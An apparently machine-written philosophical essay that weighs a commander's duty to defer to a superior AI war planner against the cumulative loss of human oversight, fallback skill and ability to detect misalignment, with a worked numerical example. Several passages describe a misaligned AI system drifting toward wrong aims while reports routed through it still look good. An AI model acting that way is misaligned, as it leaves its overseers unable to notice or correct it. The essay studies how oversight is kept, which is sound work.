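# Duties to defer to better AI in single decisions, and the cumulative loss of human control

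## The duty in each case and the loss across cases

The duty to defer is a claimed moral duty to follow an AI system's decision in a given case because it will probably lead to fewer deaths than the human alternative. For example, a commander might have two plans for the same operation, one written by the staff and one by an AI system. If the best forecast is that 40 fewer people will die under the AI system's plan, it is hard to see what could justify choosing the staff's plan.

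As long as the system plans better than the staff, each deferral (a decision in which people follow the AI's plan instead of their own) looks as justified as the last, for the same reason. But after years of such deferrals, an army may have nobody left who can supervise the system, replace it, or notice that it is pursuing the wrong aims. Military ethics, the law of armed conflict and research on how people work with automation are all relevant to this problem.

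The commander's choice is hypothetical for now because there is not yet a superior AI strategist, meaning an AI system whose military plans have demonstrably given better results than those of the best human commanders. In late 2026 armed forces use AI mainly in decision-support systems, which recommend targets, plans or assessments that a person formally approves. Well-known examples are Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel. Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, describe in *Losing the Loop* how the person using such a system drifts from decision-maker to supervisor as the software does more of the filtering and ranking. Some weapons carry out narrow tasks without human monitoring. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and attacks enemy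 radars.

### The argument from the single case

The case for following the AI system's plan runs as follows:

1. The AI system is demonstrably better than the available human planners at decisions of this kind.
2. Lives depend on the decision.
3. Deferring costs little. It does not, for instance, delay the operation or give up its objective.
4. Nothing else in this case weighs against deferring.
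5. Therefore the commander ought to follow the AI system's plan.

Premise 1 is a claim about a track record, so the commander cannot check it by examining the plan on the desk. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) illustrate the general point with an anti-malarial drug. Judging whether the drug is acceptably safe requires knowing the rate of hallucinations across many patients, not just that one patient had them. Similarly, the figure of 40 rests on how earlier plans turned out compared with what the staff would have done instead. That comparison is rarely available in war, because an army carries out only one of the two plans.

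The main philosophical support comes from the principle of unnecessary risk, which Bradley Strawser proposed in 2010 in defence of remotely piloted aircraft and which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. Such risk is allowed only if it helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser concluded that armed forces must use drones for just actions wherever drones can replace crewed aircraft without a significant loss of capability. By the same principle, a commander who chooses the more dangerous of two equally effective plans wrongs the soldiers sent to carry it out.

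However, the principle is too narrow to settle the commander's case. It concerns risk to one's own soldiers, so it gives no reason to defer if the 40 are civilians. It applies only to justified actions. It is also about equipment such as drones, which take the pilot out of danger while a person still picks the target. Strawser held that the objections to weapons that pick their own targets were strong enough to override the principle. Its clauses about other things being equal and about not making the world worse also allow for long-run harms, including a loss of human control.

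Some of Strawser's readers think his principle extends further than he took it. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen widens it to include psychological and moral risks, such as trauma and guilt, and argues that it then supports autonomous weapons as well. On this version, the machine only has to match the average human-controlled system in keeping to the laws of war, because the benefit is that soldiers are spared these risks. That would make a duty to defer much easier to trigger, though Riesen offers his argument as a strong reason against a ban, not as an all-things-considered verdict.

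It also matters who the 40 are. Michael Walzer, the just war theorist, holds that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths even at some risk to themselves. Olsthoorn illustrates the worry with the Kosovo war of 1999, in which about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody; flying lower would have made the bombing more precise but more dangerous for the crews. A plan that saves 40 soldiers by shifting the danger onto villagers would fail premise 4. If a plan lowers the risk to both soldiers and civilians, Walzer's demand gives no reason to refuse it, since refusing would expose everyone to more danger only to prove the soldiers' courage. The baseline matters too, because drones may kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would, but they also make possible strikes that nobody would have flown with a crew. The figure of 40 likewise compares only two ways of attacking, so it doesn't help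 decide whether to attack.

### What Article 57 requires

The duty to civilians comes mainly from law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in their choice of means and methods to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians, and must refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006), Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that "feasible" limits these duties to what is practicable. The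 duty is to try in good faith, and an honest mistake after proper precautions does not breach it.

Legal writers disagree about whether the article obliges a state to use the best system it has. Quéguiner acknowledges that most leave the choice of weapon to the attacker, but he argues that states which own the most precise weapons must use them wherever practically possible, though they need not buy them. He had guided bombs in mind. If his reasoning also applies to planning software, a defence ministry would not have to buy a superior AI strategist, but would be much less free to leave it idle once it had.

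Better forecasts have the same effect. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) discusses an attack that cuts off electricity to homes, hospitals and water pumps. Commanders could once foresee the knock-on effects only vaguely, so they had wide latitude in judging what was reasonable to anticipate. Software that simulates the outage narrows that latitude. A commander who ignores an estimate of 40 deaths is in a weaker legal position than one who never had the estimate.

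The same article also requires people to remain able to doubt. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty binds those who carry out the attack as well as those who planned it. In Quéguiner's example, a tank driver with orders to fire on a bridge sees civilians sheltering underneath. The driver may not assume that the planners have allowed for them. In April 1999, after several strikes on what they took for a military convoy in Yugoslavia, NATO planners grew suspicious of its size and sent a slower aircraft to look. They called off the attacks when it reported civilian vehicles.

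Lawyers disagree about whether a human must do the doubting. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it, so a machine may do it if it does it well and has passed a rigorous weapons review. He thinks the rule about choosing the least dangerous target even supports using autonomous systems. The ICRC, as he reports, holds that the people who plan and carry out attacks must make these judgements themselves and that AI systems must leave them able to do so. States have not settled the matter. Even on Jensen's view, Article 57 permits a machine to choose but does not require people to stop checking it. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines how checks can reduce false positives at each stage, from the legal definition of a target to finding it on the ground.

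### The argument from repetition

The opposing argument accepts that the AI system plans better and turns on what happens when people act on that fact every time:

1. Each deferral slightly weakens people's ability to oversee the AI system, to do its work without it, or to notice misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that differ from those its developers or users intend.
2. If the duty to defer holds in every case, people who honour it will defer every time.
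3. The small losses add up, and beyond some point people cannot easily reverse them.
4. A state in that position could not correct a failing or misaligned system, and the resulting harm could exceed everything that deferring had saved.
5. Therefore people ought not to defer every time, even if no single deferral looks wrong.

The argument requires only a real chance that the system is misaligned, or will become so after a later update, together with the loss of the means to find out. The added hazard is the increase in the chance of a catastrophic, uncorrected failure that comes from one more deferral or from a policy of deferring. For one deferral, this increase may be minute, and a commander who weighed it against 40 lives would seem to have lost all sense of proportion. The two arguments conflict over whether the commander must count it anyway under premise 4 of the single-case argument.

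There are three kinds of loss, and a state can suffer any of them without the others. One is the loss of oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, stop or overrule what an AI system does. An army can lose oversight while its planners are still highly skilled, because the system issues plans faster than anyone can read them. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warns that attacks at AI speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and says that a party that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use lack of time as an excuse.

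Fallback capacity is the trained people, procedures and equipment that an army needs to do the task without the AI. Suppose a ministry closes its staff colleges but keeps a competent audit office with the authority to switch the system off. The ministry still has oversight, but it has nothing to put in the system's place, so that authority is close to useless in the middle of a war.

Officers need independent information about results to notice misalignment. They may have the authority to stop the system and the skill to replace it, yet never see a reason to do either, because every damage report reaches them through the software that chose the targets. Annett and Giordano describe a similar loop, in which commanders infer outcomes from the system's data instead of observing them directly, and come to judge success by whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. The system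 could then drift towards the wrong aims while its results still looked good. An army might also see that the system is going wrong but have no way to stop it or do without it.

### Automation bias, deskilling and the irony of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss problems it has not flagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, and of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Both conditions would hold for busy staff whose system has an excellent record.

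The effect varies with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for the result, and soldiers may be less prone to it than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated about AI and less susceptible to the effect. This is the first direct experimental evidence on a military population, and it counts against any claim that erosion is inevitable. More importantly here, the paper also warns that an army can go wrong through standing procedures that instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case no individual's bias is to blame. A duty to defer could become such a procedure if it were written into doctrine.

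Deskilling is the loss of a person's or profession's skill because a machine now does the task they used to practise. It develops more slowly than automation bias and is harder to correct through training, because people no longer practise the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect studies in which sustained use of AI was associated with weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormalities. They worry most about beginners, who may never build the skill. In an army, the damage can outlast any one officer's career, because today's commanders learned to plan without the system and their successors may not have.

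Deskilling matters more because supervising automation is hard, as Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied control rooms in process industries, pointed out. Her "irony of automation" is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) notes that people who monitor automation therefore cannot really be unskilled. The machine handles the routine cases, and the person has to handle the ones nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues describe the other half of the irony, which is that the operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade as the machine does more. An officer who has approved two hundred of an AI system's plans still needs to be able to spot a badly wrong one, but has had two hundred fewer chances to develop that skill.

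### A trend or a ratchet

None of this establishes premise 3 of the argument from repetition, that the losses become hard to reverse. Armies may defer more each year only because the systems improve, and that trend can reverse. If an enemy learns to fool the software and the software loses its advantage, the staff go back to writing plans. In a ratchet, by contrast, each handover of decisions makes the next more likely and a return harder. One can tell a trend from a ratchet by holding the quality of the AI system fixed and asking whether past deferrals alone still raise the chance of the next one.

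Deskilling gives one reason to think they do. Suppose that the staff, out of practice, now write plans that would lead to 20 more deaths than their old ones. The gap between their plan and the AI system's grows from 40 lives to 60, although the AI system has not improved. Judged case by case, the duty to defer is now stronger because of earlier deferrals.

There are other possible mechanisms. Simpson and Müller note that people find it easier to forgo a future gain than to give up a benefit they already count on, which is why they wanted the debate about autonomous weapons to take place before the weapons existed. If Quéguiner is right about weapons already in the arsenal, the law has a similar asymmetry. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential technical loop, which they have not measured. Developers train AI models on human feedback, so careless approvals could shape the next version.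 The strength of any of these mechanisms depends largely on how hard it is to go back. If a few months of exercises can restore a planning staff, the army has lost much less than if the last people who could teach the subject have retired.

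## Whether duties that hold one by one also hold together

Even without a ratchet, a series of deferrals could end badly although each one looked right. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* explains that each choice seems to serve the chooser's concerns perfectly well, but the series as a whole does not. The best-known examples come from moral philosophy and economics, and each only partly resembles repeated deferral.

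### Parfit's each-we dilemmas

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger and who cannot communicate. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children survive. If both save the other's, six survive. Whatever one parent does, the other can keep one more of their own children alive by saving their own. Parfit calls this an each-we dilemma, a case in which if each person does better by a theory's standards, all of them together do worse by those same standards.

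The dilemma arises because ordinary morality gives different people different aims. Parfit finds the same structure in obligations to patients, pupils, clients and fellow citizens, and a commander's obligation to their own brigade is similar. Suppose an army has ten brigades, and each commander's deferral saves 40 soldiers in their own brigade but weakens oversight, which later causes five deaths in every brigade. Deferring then saves a net 35 lives in the commander's own brigade, whatever the others do. But if all ten defer, the 40 lives saved in each brigade are outweighed by 50 deaths, a net loss of ten.

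Parfit's remedy is to revise the duty so that people stop giving priority to their own once enough others will do the same. In this example, a brigade that holds back does better than it would under universal deferral only if at least nine of the ten hold back.

The dilemma disappears if every commander counts all soldiers equally. Each deferral then saves 40 lives but causes 50 deaths, so it is wrong even when judged alone. Parfit argues that this holds in general, because a theory that gives everyone the same aims cannot produce an each-we dilemma. It can still leave a group in a second-best pattern that nobody can improve by acting differently alone. The duty to defer usually counts all lives equally. If commanders follow it and more people die as a result, the most likely explanation is that someone failed to count some of the harm.

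The same conflict can arise within one life. Parfit gives his own untidiness as an example. At any given moment he gets more done by not tidying up, but because he never tidies up, he gets less done at every later moment. A ministry that tries each year to minimise that year's casualties could likewise have more casualties every year than if it had looked further ahead.

### Small chances and imperceptible harms

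Parfit describes five "mistakes in moral mathematics" that lead people to overlook harms. One is to credit each person with a share of a joint result instead of the difference that person makes. Another is to consider only the effects of single acts and ignore the effects of sets of acts. The other three are to ignore very small chances, very small effects, and imperceptible effects, even when they affect huge numbers of people or recur a huge number of times.

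Small risks are the clearest case. Suppose that each of the many components in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored all chances that small would soon have a catastrophe, because the components in many reactors would together run that risk a million times within a few days.

To examine imperceptible effects, Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they inflict severe pain. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts very wrongly, though no victim could tell if one torturer had stayed at home. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, connects such effects to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly caused many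 people slight harm that they could not perceive.

A commander who dismisses the added hazard of one deferral because nobody could detect it makes the same kind of mistake. But unlike pressing the torturers' button, the deferral also does some good, because it saves 40 people. Parfit's cases show that the commander must count the hazard, but they don't show whether it outweighs the 40 lives.

### The self-torturer

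In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) reached a similar result with one person whose preferences never change. Quinn imagines a medical device that applies electric current to the wearer's body and has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the wearer may stay put or receive $10,000 to move up one setting, but may never go back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so there always seems to be a good reason to move up. But the highest settings are so painful that the wearer would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

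The case is a good model of a ratchet because the wearer cannot permanently go back. The wearer can, however, try out all the settings every week, while a ministry cannot briefly try losing oversight and then restore it. Another difference favours deferral. The wearer's money is plainly not worth the agony, whereas a state that regretted a thousand deferrals, each of which saved 40 people, would have to value what it had lost above 40,000 lives. That could be right if the loss of control endangers millions, but it is not obvious.

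It also matters how the harm builds up. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare two hypotheses about smoking. The first is that every cigarette does a little damage, which accumulates. The second is that every cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing a dangerous mutation. Deferral probably does harm in both ways. Planners gradually lose their skills, and a misaligned system might have some small chance of causing a disaster in any given operation.

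Cumulative harm is easier to deal with. Philosophy, et cetera (2011) points out that the self-torturer's neighbouring settings cannot all feel the same, since setting 0 would then feel the same as setting 1,000. Some steps must therefore do harm that the wearer fails to notice. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy for detecting such harm. The wearer tries the settings many times and describes the pain each time. She might call it "moderate" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next, which is evidence of a real difference. An army could similarly look for a slow decline in its planners' performance by scoring them on many exercises.

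This method does not help when the chances are independent, because each choice is then exactly like the last. On the standard theory of rational choice, a smoker with stable preferences should either always smoke or never smoke. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to protect her health seems perfectly rational.

### The tyranny of small decisions

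In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how markets can produce results that their customers would have rejected. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his description of a hundred consumers who each choose some small option. The market responds with a large change, which they might have voted against if anyone had asked them. Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers preferred other transport in good weather and needed the train mainly in bad weather. Their fares did not cover its costs, so the service closed, and they never had the chance to pay to keep it in reserve.

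The loss of fallback capacity closely resembles this case. The staff college closes because hardly any operations use its graduates, though no commander who follows the AI system's plan is choosing to close it. The figures on use do not reflect what the college would be worth if the AI system failed. Unlike the travellers, though, commanders have a common superior. A ministry can ask directly whether the country wants an army that cannot plan without this system.

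### Counting the harm of each deferral

One could resolve the conflict by denying that the duty was ever conclusive in the single case. If each deferral slightly raises the chance of a disaster, there is always a reason not to defer, and premise 4 of the single-case argument is false. The commander should count the added risk at its actual size, as Parfit's engineer should, and weigh it against the 40 lives. If the disaster would kill a million people, the 40 lives outweigh the added risk as long as that risk is below one in 25,000.

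The commander has to count the difference that this deferral makes, which may not equal its share of the eventual harm. In Parfit's example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise the lift and save them. A fifth person who joins them could claim a one-fifth share of the rescue, or 20 lives. But the fifth person makes no difference there, and could have saved ten people elsewhere.

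This causes trouble for the approach. Suppose nine brigades already depend on the AI system so heavily that the army has lost its fallback capacity. If the tenth refuses to defer, it loses 40 soldiers without restoring that capacity. Parfit holds that acts can be wrong as part of a set. For example, if two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, both act wrongly, though neither makes a difference. But he also thinks people need to make sacrifices for a common good only if enough others will, which a commander acting alone cannot arrange.

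A more basic objection is that if the harms of deferring just add up, and each deferral does more good than harm, then the whole series does more good than harm. The argument from repetition then fails, and the army should go on deferring. The argument works only if the harm per deferral rises as deferrals accumulate, or if they lead to a loss so grave that no number of saved lives makes up for it. Also, no one can measure an added hazard of one in 25,000 for a single operation, and a commander with 40 lives at stake will be tempted to round it down to zero.

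### Binding policies and the charge of rule-worship

Another answer is that the duty is real in each case, but the state should bind itself in advance by a general policy. An army, for example, might have its staff plan every tenth operation without the AI system. Andreou reports in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015) that Quinn gave this kind of answer about the self-torturer. Quinn held that a reasonable strategy still binds a person later if it correctly anticipated everything that would happen, including the person's later preferences. Andreou notes that this means rejecting the prevailing theory, on which stopping is impermissible as long as the person would prefer to stop one setting higher.

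Suppose 40 more people will die if the staff plan the tenth operation. One exception would hardly affect the staff's skills, so keeping to the policy looks like what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which means following a rule even when breaking it would better serve the rule's own purpose. It is hard to see how an officer could justify the decision to the family of a soldier who died because the staff kept to the schedule.

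The best reply draws on what Tenenbaum and Raffman call vague projects. Writing a book takes many mornings of work, but no single morning is essential, and on many mornings there is something better to do. A writer who does the better thing every time never finishes the book. Keeping a staff competent is the same kind of project. If a good case for an exception justifies skipping the tenth operation, an equally good case will justify skipping the twentieth and the thirtieth. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore think that the right choice within a series can differ from the right choice in isolation. The self-torturer may accept a one-off offer, but must stop at some point if the offers continue.

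This shows that the policy serves a purpose, but not that these 40 people must die for it. The staff must plan some operations, but the army can choose ones in which their plan would lead to few deaths, or use exercises in which it would lead to none. The charge of rule-worship is strong against a blind quota and much weaker against a policy that selects operations this way. The policy cannot, however, exempt every operation in which lives are at stake, because that would exempt nearly all of them.

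Even a good policy will sometimes lead an officer to refuse the AI system's plan when the officer should have followed it. Parfit calls a similar case "blameless wrongdoing": a wrong act by someone whose motives are so valuable that it would be wrong to lose them. On this view, the officer is not to blame, but the critic is right that the refusal was wrong.

### Accepting the loss

One can also accept both the duties and the loss. On this view, commanders who save their soldiers do right every time, and if the army ends up unable to control its machines, that is a tragedy but nobody is to blame. Parfit considers a similar defence of self-interest as a theory of what is rational for each person. The theory does not imply that things will go well if everyone follows it, so it does not fail in its own terms when they go badly.

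Parfit thinks the defence fails for morality, which on most views is about how we should all act. He says that morality is not "a set of pointless rules, intended merely to test our obedience". The duty to defer exists because lives matter, so it defeats its own purpose if all commanders follow it and each loses more soldiers as a result.

However, this objection works only when the losses fall on the people the duty is meant to protect. If deferral saves today's soldiers but endangers people born fifty years from now, the duty does not defeat itself, but it helps some people at the expense of others, and someone has to decide whether that is fair. If the lives saved exceed the expected losses, and later people do not bear an unfair share of the risk, accepting the loss may be right.

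### What a commander owes and what a ministry owes

Separating the commander's duty from the ministry's eases much of the conflict. A commander has ordered particular people into danger and owes them special care. He or she also sees only a few of the army's deferrals before moving to another post. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who, at each step, has forgotten the earlier ones, attributes his pain to an accidental injury and expects no further offers. It seems rational for him to accept each offer, even though he ends in agony. A commander may be in a similar position, and malpractice law can put doctors in one too by judging their decisions one patient at a time.

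The ministry has records of every operation and expects more operations, so it has no such excuse. It also has better means of acting. Parfit distinguishes political solutions, which change people's situation, from psychological ones, which change the people themselves, and notes that situations are often easier to change. A ministry can change the situation by ordering its staff to plan certain operations themselves. It then takes responsibility for the extra risk, and no commander has to sacrifice soldiers because of a personal theory about the army's future.

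But the ministry also sends these soldiers into danger, so Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk applies to it. The ministry can justify the extra risk only if real operations keep its planners competent in a way that safer means, such as simulators, cannot. Its duty to later generations is genuine but easy to abuse, because people who do not yet exist cannot dispute what it does in their name.

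Ministries can also face each-we dilemmas with one another. Parfit thinks that two rival states may face a true dilemma over secret weapons research, because each must choose without knowing what the other has done. He doubts that they face one over deployment, which each can see and respond to. Deferral to AI may be closer to secret research, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or an AI wrote an army's plans.

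### Slippery slopes and Strawser's answer

A thousand deferrals of the same kind may do damage even if none of them leads to a worse step. This argument from repetition differs from a slippery-slope argument, though a critic might dismiss it as one. A slippery-slope argument opposes a harmless step because it will lead to a different and worse one. Deferral could also spread, for example from supply routes to air strikes, and that would be a slippery slope in the usual sense. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that someone who makes a slippery-slope argument need only claim that the first step makes the next more likely, not inevitable.

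Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, asks how one decision makes another more likely. Volokh finds many different mechanisms, and several could apply to deferral:

- **Lower costs.** An army that has paid for the data links, computers and training that let an AI system plan supply routes can extend it to air strikes cheaply.
- **Changed attitudes.** Volokh suggests that people often take the existence of a rule as evidence that the reasons for it are sound. What they infer depends on what they think those reasons are. If officers believe the army defers on supply routes because the AI system is better, they will probably want to defer on strikes too. They have less reason to if they believe it defers there because mistakes are easy to correct.
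- **Administrative burden.** A middle position may collapse because it is too much work. Volokh notes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test was so hard to apply. A rule to defer "except in unusual cases" would similarly require someone to decide, under time pressure, which cases are unusual.
- **Dislike of the middle.** Some people prefer either extreme to a compromise. An officer might accept human planning or full automation, but resent having to sign plans that there is no time to check.

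An army can look for each of these and try to block it. Refusing the first step also has a downside. Volokh points out that the best policy may be unattainable because people who support it in principle fear what it will lead to. If a ministry keeps an AI system away from supply convoys for that reason, soldiers the system would have saved will die. One remedy is to rule out the worse step in advance, and Volokh sees constitutions as tools for doing this.

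Strawser gives much the same answer to the charge that drones will lead to fully autonomous weapons. According to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), he replies that nobody has shown this must happen. States can keep using drones while banning autonomous weapons, and he recommends that Western nations do so. Bans of this kind are possible, since many states agreed in 1997 to give up anti-personnel mines, which armies had used for decades.

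His reply is effective against the claim that the slide is inevitable, but less so against the claim that drones make it more likely. Drones depend on data links that limit how armies can use them, which is a reason to want drones that need no pilot. The argument has also spread, as Riesen's wider version of the principle on the Blog of the APA shows.

The reply is even weaker for deferral. A ban on autonomous weapons can depend on whether a person or a machine picks the target. Repeated deferral has no similar dividing line, because a commander signs the thousandth plan just as he or she signed the first. A ban on repeated deferral would have to set a requirement that inspectors could measure, such as how often the staff must plan an operation on their own.

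## A worked example: a defence ministry with a better AI strategist

An invented case with illustrative figures helps show when the argument from repetition succeeds. A defence ministry at war makes 200 operational decisions a year. For each decision, it has one plan from its staff and one from a superior AI strategist. About 240 people die in an operation that follows the staff's plan, and about 200 in one that follows the AI's. Each deferral to the AI therefore saves about 40 lives, and deferring every time saves about 8,000 a year.

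Suppose a catastrophic, uncorrected failure of the AI system would kill 10 million people. The expected deaths from deferring are 10 million times the added hazard, and the ministry can compare them with the lives that deferring saves.

### The break-even hazard

The break-even hazard is the level at which expected deaths equal lives saved. Here it is 8,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.08 percentage points a year, which works out to one in 250,000 for a single deferral.

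If full deferral adds 0.5 points a year, it causes 50,000 expected deaths, or 250 per deferral, and the ministry should not do it. If it adds 0.02 points, it causes 2,000 expected deaths, or 10 per deferral, and deferring saves a net 6,000 lives. Someone who accepts every premise about the AI system's skill can reach either conclusion, depending on the size of this increase, which nobody has measured.

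Forecasts of nuclear war help show how large 0.08 points is. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 points a year. So deferral loses only if the risk it adds is about a third of the experts' estimate, or more than the superforecasters' entire estimate. That is a lot of risk for one ministry's planning software to add, though less far-fetched if the ministry has nuclear weapons.

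The same survey gives reason to distrust such estimates. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of five, even though people have studied the danger for decades, and they fall on either side of 0.08 points. If estimates of the added hazard varied as much, the ministry would not know whether to defer.

The AI system might also make other catastrophes less likely, for example by spotting a false alarm or planning operations less likely to provoke a nuclear-armed enemy. The ministry should subtract this benefit from the added hazard. The median expert in the survey thought that a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the nuclear risk by a quarter. If the AI system reduced the risk by as much, it would save about 6,000 expected lives a year on the experts' figures, nearly as many as it saves in ordinary operations. That could easily change the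 decision in a close case. But it could not justify deferral at an added hazard of 0.5 points, because even eliminating the entire nuclear risk, as the experts estimate it, would offset only half of that hazard.

### Steady hazards and thresholds

The result also depends on how the hazard builds up over the 200 decisions. Suppose first that it is steady, so that each deferral carries the same small chance of disaster whatever came before. At 0.5 points a year, that chance is one in 40,000 per deferral. Each deferral then saves 40 lives but loses an expected 250, so it is wrong even on its own. At 0.02 points, every deferral is right. With a steady hazard, the ministry should therefore defer always or never, whether it judges the decisions one at a time or as a series.

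They differ if there is a threshold. Suppose the staff can supervise the AI system as long as they plan at least 51 operations a year themselves. Then the first 149 deferrals add no hazard and save 5,960 lives. The 150th would save 40 more but add the full 0.5 points of hazard, which amounts to 50,000 expected deaths. The ministry should therefore stop at 149, even though the AI system would plan the other 51 operations better and save 2,040 more lives a year in them.

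A ministry that overshoots is like the army whose first nine brigades already depend on the AI system. Deferrals 151 to 200 don't add to that year's hazard, so each is a net gain of 40 lives. The threshold matters only if crossing it raises the hazard enough. If crossing added only 0.02 points, the ministry would lose 2,000 expected lives by crossing but save 2,040 through that deferral and the 50 after it, so it would do very slightly better to keep deferring.

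In practice the ministry would not know where the threshold lies. Suppose it is equally likely to lie at any of the 200 deferrals. Each deferral then has a one-in-200 chance of causing 50,000 expected deaths, which again comes to 250 per deferral. The risk is again similar to a steady hazard, and on these figures the ministry should not defer even once. Never deferring would lose lives, because on average about 100 deferrals would have been safe. Knowing the threshold in advance would save an average of 3,980 lives a year, so regular exercises that measure how well the staff still plan are worth a good deal of money.

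Here, a long run without trouble is less reassuring than it looks. If the ministry somehow knows that its first 100 deferrals were safe, the threshold must lie among the next 100. The next deferral then has a one-in-100 chance of crossing it and carries 500 expected deaths, twice as many as the first deferral.

### The growing gap

So far, each of the staff's plans has led to 240 deaths, however rarely the staff make plans. Suppose instead that their plans get 5% worse with each year out of practice, while the AI system does not improve. The 5% figure may be optimistic. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites one study in which doctors did 21% worse without AI after 12 weeks of using it.

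| Years without practice | Deaths under a staff plan | Deaths under an AI plan | Gap | Apparent saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 200 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 252 | 200 | 52 | 10,400 |
| 2 | 265 | 200 | 65 | 12,900 |
| 3 | 278 | 200 | 78 | 15,600 |

The gap nearly doubles in three years, and so does the break-even hazard if the ministry recalculates it against its current staff. Suppose the added hazard is 0.12 points, or 12,000 expected deaths a year. At the start, deferring saves only 8,000 lives, so the ministry should not defer. Three years later, the same policy seems to save 15,600 lives and to be clearly right, although neither the AI system nor the hazard has changed.

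The commander faces a real gap of 78 lives between the available plans. But the ministry should judge its policy by what a practised staff could do, and attribute the other 38 lives to past deferrals. If the ministry went back to human planning and the staff regained their skill on real operations, as fast as they had lost it, about 14,900 more people would die over the three years of recovery than if the staff had stayed in practice. Retraining through exercises could prevent most of those deaths.

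Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn this feedback into two equations. Human skill, θ, and the share of tasks that people delegate, p, both run from 0 to 1:

- dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]
- dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the equation for skill, people gain skill by practising the tasks they keep and lose it through disuse at a rate set by Δ. In the equation for delegation, people delegate more when the AI system's skill, a, exceeds their own, and less when it doesn't. The constant κ sets how fast they adjust.

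The system has two stable end states, one in which people are fully skilled and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. Which one they reach depends on where they start, and two groups that start only slightly apart can end up at opposite extremes. With a better AI, a wider range of starting points leads to the unskilled state.

The two extremes appear only because people adjust their reliance to recent results. If they fix the share of delegated tasks, p, in advance, skill settles at a single level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ at 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, skill settles at 60% of the maximum if people delegate a quarter of the tasks, and at a third if they delegate half. This favours binding policies. A ministry that fixes its number of deferrals loses some skill but avoids the spiral that comes from deferring whenever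 the AI system is ahead.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that delegation can improve performance at first and worsen it later. That result is less useful here because it depends on people who practise eventually outperforming the AI system, and even the best human commanders may never outperform a superior AI strategist. Their model therefore supports the idea of a ratchet, but not the claim that deferring will cause more deaths in ordinary operations, so the case against constant deferral still has to rest on the added hazard.

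Park and colleagues propose a similar model that adds social pressure to delegate. In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of their capability while the AI's capability is below 0.80 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They keep 59% at 0.85, 16% at 0.90, and less than 5% at 0.95. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI leaves them with 92% more capability than they would have otherwise. For the ministry, that would mean 40 operations a year without AI, and 1,600 lives lost if it chose them at random.

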